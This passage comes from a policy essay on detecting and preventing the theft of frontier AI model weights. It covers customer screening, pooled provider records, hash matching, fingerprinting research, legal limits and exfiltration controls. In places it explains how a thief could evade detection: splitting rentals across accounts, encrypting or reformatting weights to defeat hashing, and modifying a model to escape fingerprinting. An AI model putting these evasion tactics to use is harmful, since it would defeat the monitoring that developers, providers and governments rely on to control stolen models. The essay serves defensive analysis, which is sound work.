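The documents are more useful if someone verifies who is behind them. For high-risk chip sales, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends collecting the names of parent companies, owners and executives, along with the intended use. Software would then check this information against corporate filings and US government blacklists. Cloud providers could run the same checks on their customers.

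The paper rates this kind of check as moderately effective. It can expose a hidden owner, but only if the filings contain the connection. Because it takes place before the sale, it can't show what the customer does later. Comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business gets a low rating.

Determined smugglers prepare for much tougher checks than these. According to a 2026 US indictment, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had serial-number stickers put on dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

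Cloud providers could reduce the burden on honest customers by verifying a company's owners once, instead of each time it opens an account. *Provable Compliance* (2026) reports that US banks have been allowed to do this since February 2026. Under this approach, a cloud customer with accounts for testing, billing and live service would go through one check, and the provider would know that the accounts belonged together. A thief who presented the twelve accounts as unrelated companies would have to pass a separate check for each.

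### Pooling customer records

If the thief has three accounts at each of four providers, the providers can compare only 12 pairs of accounts when each checks its own records, but all 66 pairs if they pool them. If each pair has a 2% chance of sharing a revealing detail, such as a payment card, pooling raises the chance of finding at least one link from 22% to 74%. These figures assume the pairs are independent, which they would not be in practice, but the gain from pooling could still be large.

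Pooling also produces false links. A pool of 20,000 accounts contains about 200 million pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a million matched by chance, there would be about 200 false links to investigate. The providers would have to compare specific details, such as card numbers and verified owners, and ignore common ones, such as the city or the type of chip.

The combined rentals would still be below the November threshold, so the useful discovery would be that twelve supposedly unrelated customers are a single customer.

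Cloud providers already share some customer data. Heim and colleagues found privacy policies that allow providers to exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that chip exporters upload standardized customer reports to a government platform, where software would compare them with export licenses and shipping records to find missing reports. Renting out a chip leaves no shipping record, so a similar platform for cloud companies would need another check, such as audits of how much capacity each customer received. The paper calls such audits new and relatively invasive.

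Providers have commercial reasons to object to a pooled record. It would show who rents how much from whom, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with some of their own cloud customers in AI. An independent body could limit the exposure by collecting the identifiers in scrambled form and revealing only the matches. If providers then agreed on which customers to refuse, they might violate competition law.

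The main concern for individuals is privacy, because a single database of identity and payment details from many companies would attract hackers.

The pool would also have to include providers in other countries. If one of the thief's four providers stayed out, the others could still compare 36 pairs, but a thief who knew about the pool would choose only providers outside it. Heim and colleagues therefore consider adoption by many countries essential. Tan expects countries that host data centers to resist, because they would lose business and the United States would gain authority over infrastructure in their territory.

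### A warning from the developer

A developer that discovers a theft could tell cloud providers what to look for, such as the size of the model's files, the memory and chips it needs, any unusual software configuration, and any names or internet addresses connected with the intrusion.

Such a warning could narrow the search considerably. Suppose one provider has 20,000 accounts that serve models, and three belong to the thief. If 5% of the accounts opened after the theft, 1,000 remain. If one in 20 of those loads about 700 gigabytes of weights, the provider has 50 accounts to review, including the thief's three. Reviewing all 50 would take one analyst a little over a year, or five analysts about ten weeks.

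Some open models are almost as large, so a file's hash, a short code that software calculates from its contents, would identify a stolen model much better than the file's size. Identical files have identical hashes. Online services already use this method to find known images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google did not act as a government agent when it did so, because no law required it to search. By that reasoning, Lu's constitutional objections would be weakest if a cloud company chose to look for stolen weights to enforce its own terms.

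The hash comparison would fail, however, if the thief encrypted the file with a private key or converted it to another number format, because either change would alter the hash. The provider could still see roughly how much data the customer stored and when.

Developers may also hesitate to send warnings. The details could help a rival estimate the size of a secret model, and news of the theft could alarm investors. A provider that cut off an honest customer because of a vague description might have to pay damages. Most importantly, the developer has to know about the theft, and it may not notice because copying a file leaves the original in place.

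### Recognizing the model by its answers

A model's answers can identify it even when the provider can't see the file. Researchers compare the answers of a suspect service with those of a known model, a technique they call fingerprinting. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same short prompts and compare the first token of each answer:

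similarity = prompts with the same first token ÷ all prompts

Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so no fixed level of agreement proves that two models are related. Nikolić and colleagues therefore compare the suspect model with both the original and several unrelated models. They report a match only if the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models.

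*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, it selects 40 that the original model gets wrong. The original must give the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model must usually choose a different answer. One example compares Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, with a version tuned to follow instructions and with an unrelated model. The tuned version gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and the unrelated model to 10. With 40 random questions, the counts were closer, at 32 and 21.

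*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asks for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and repeats each question many times. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 strongly favored 47. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about obscure facts, on which a model often repeats its own particular wrong answer. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) fits its questions to the service's subject so that a medical assistant, for example, does not refuse to answer.

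| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | More than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights | Found 80–90% of derived models; 90–95% of reported matches were right |
| The same method, repeated in *Witness Overlap* (2026) | 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs | Found 146 related pairs (91%), with one false match |
| Zhang and colleagues | 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, up to 14 billion weights | Found 88% at a false-match rate of 1% |
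| Li and colleagues | Choosing the right model from 27 | Right 81% of the time |
| Bruckner | 165 commercially available models | 7.3% missed matches and 7.3% false matches |
| Fang and colleagues | 16 commercial services | Caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarm in 16 honest cases |

The results depend heavily on prompt format. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the older method of Nikolić and colleagues found only 19% of related models at a false-match rate of 1%, far fewer than in *Witness Overlap*. When every model received its questions as plain text, the older method ranked the pairs of models slightly better than *Stemma* did. A public service normally adds its own instructions to what users type, so the harder main test is closer to the case of a stolen model.

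Bruckner and Fang et al. studied a different problem, whether a service runs the model it advertises, but their work is relevant here because it covers large commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their methods need a trustworthy copy for comparison, which the developer of a stolen model has. Bruckner also could not distinguish one flagship service, sold as a company's own model, from an open Qwen model. He does not allege deception, but the case shows that fingerprinting can reveal unannounced connections between models.

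These tests are cheap and fast enough to run on many services. Fang and colleagues' test costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra once the reference answers exist, and Zhang and colleagues' takes 38 seconds. False matches are a bigger problem, because of the base rates explained earlier. Among 20,000 services, Bruckner's error rate would produce nearly 1,500 false matches. The rate in *Witness Overlap* would produce about eight, though one error in 2,400 pairs is too few for a reliable estimate. The developer could retest the flagged services with another method.

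Even a correct match has an innocent explanation if the service forwards questions to the developer's official product. The developer can check by searching its records for the test questions. If they aren't there, and no licensed partner runs the service, a stolen copy becomes much more likely. Zhang and colleagues still warn against basing an accusation on a fingerprint alone.

If the thief in the example ran a public service, fingerprinting would be the most promising of these proposals. The developer could sign up like any other user and query the model. Spreading the replicas across many accounts or regions wouldn't prevent this, because they would all run the same model. The developer might then be able to trace the service's internet addresses to the cloud companies hosting it. But if a team of 20 used the model privately, outsiders couldn't query it.

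A thief could also change the model. In Bruckner's study, a model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 with extensive further training gave answers more like Qwen's than like those of any Llama model. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against someone trying to avoid recognition.

### How far a government could make providers look

A government could order cloud companies to open their customers' files. Lu expects the Fourth Amendment to protect encrypted content but not ordinary account records. She also raises an objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them.

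Lu bases her argument on court decisions that treat some computer code as speech. If the government made Amazon write software to break its own encryption, the company would have to contradict its public promises about privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts settled the question. An order covering every cloud customer would be much broader than one covering a single phone, so Lu thinks it would probably fail. Other legal scholars reply that code that only performs a function is not speech.

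Providers could instead ask for consent in their terms of service, but US courts disagree about how much that achieves. In 2010, a federal appeals court decided that an internet company's right to access emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. In 2020, a federal court in California ruled that a customer who had accepted Microsoft's terms had consented to the company scanning his files.

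Supporters of screening can reply that most of their proposals don't require access to a customer's prompts or weights. They rely on names, payment details, chip counts and hours of use, which reveal far less and which providers already collect. Lu expects courts to allow a duty to report such facts. She is more doubtful about a duty to judge whether a customer's model could be dangerous, because that calls for an opinion. A duty to report customers who "might" have a stolen model would have the same weakness.

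The reply is less convincing for detailed telemetry. Researchers have used power and temperature readings to identify the architecture of small models, which a company may want to keep secret. Pooling records adds to the problem, since years of records from many providers reveal more about a customer than one bill. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court considered how much phone location records reveal in combination. Lu accepts that limiting what regulators receive protects privacy but also makes oversight less useful.

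New hardware could make a stolen model easier or harder to find. Manufacturers might build chips that run only licensed models, but wider use of confidential computing could hide a stolen model completely from its host. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss the related idea of chips that record traces of their work for confidential inspection. They designed their proposals for thousands of chips running for months, and much of the technology does not exist yet. They warn that governments could abuse such systems, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

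Baker and colleagues also suggest programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, which need no new technology. These could help find even a small private operation, if someone involved knows the model is stolen and is willing to talk.

### The case for letting foreign developers rent

Strict screening might also drive customers away from the clouds where someone can observe them. Tan, writing before the November rule, explains that renting cloud computing gives the US government insight into Chinese AI developers' work. US surveillance law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. A customer who moves to a private data center no longer leaves records with those companies.

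Access to rented chips also gives Washington something to withhold later. Tan compares it to a lever that Washington can pull only once, after which China would have even more reason to build its own chips. China might retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

These arguments have limits. Tan considers the value of the intelligence an open question, and Chinese companies probably prefer clouds in other countries because the US government can see less there. Monitoring a customer also doesn't stop it from using the chips. The November rule is a compromise, since a license application gives the government information it would not get from an excluded customer.

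How serious a rental looks also depends on what the customer uses it for. Tan notes that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, remotely used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, far too few to train a new frontier model. But that is eight times as many chips as the thief rents in the example, and they are newer and faster. A policy that tolerates such rentals because they are too small for frontier training would let a thief rent more than enough chips to run a stolen model.

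### Stopping the theft

All these measures begin after the weights are stolen, so the strongest protection is to prevent the theft. Cloud companies share that task when they host the developer. According to Heim and colleagues, the cloud company usually secures the buildings, hardware and network, while the customer protects its own data and decides which employees have access. If both follow good practice, this stops most opportunistic attackers but is "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend stricter security standards for companies that host frontier models.

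The theft may be easier to notice than anything the thief does later. A service with 288 chips exchanges about 95 gigabytes of text with its users per day, so copying out 700 gigabytes of weights would add more than a week's normal traffic. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take minutes. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take six and a half days, which would give security staff time to intervene. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a storage device, so the developer would also have to restrict physical access.

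Once the thief has a copy of the model, providers can only interrupt its use. Even if they found all twelve accounts and shut down the 36 nodes, the thief would still have the file and could load it again on chips rented elsewhere.
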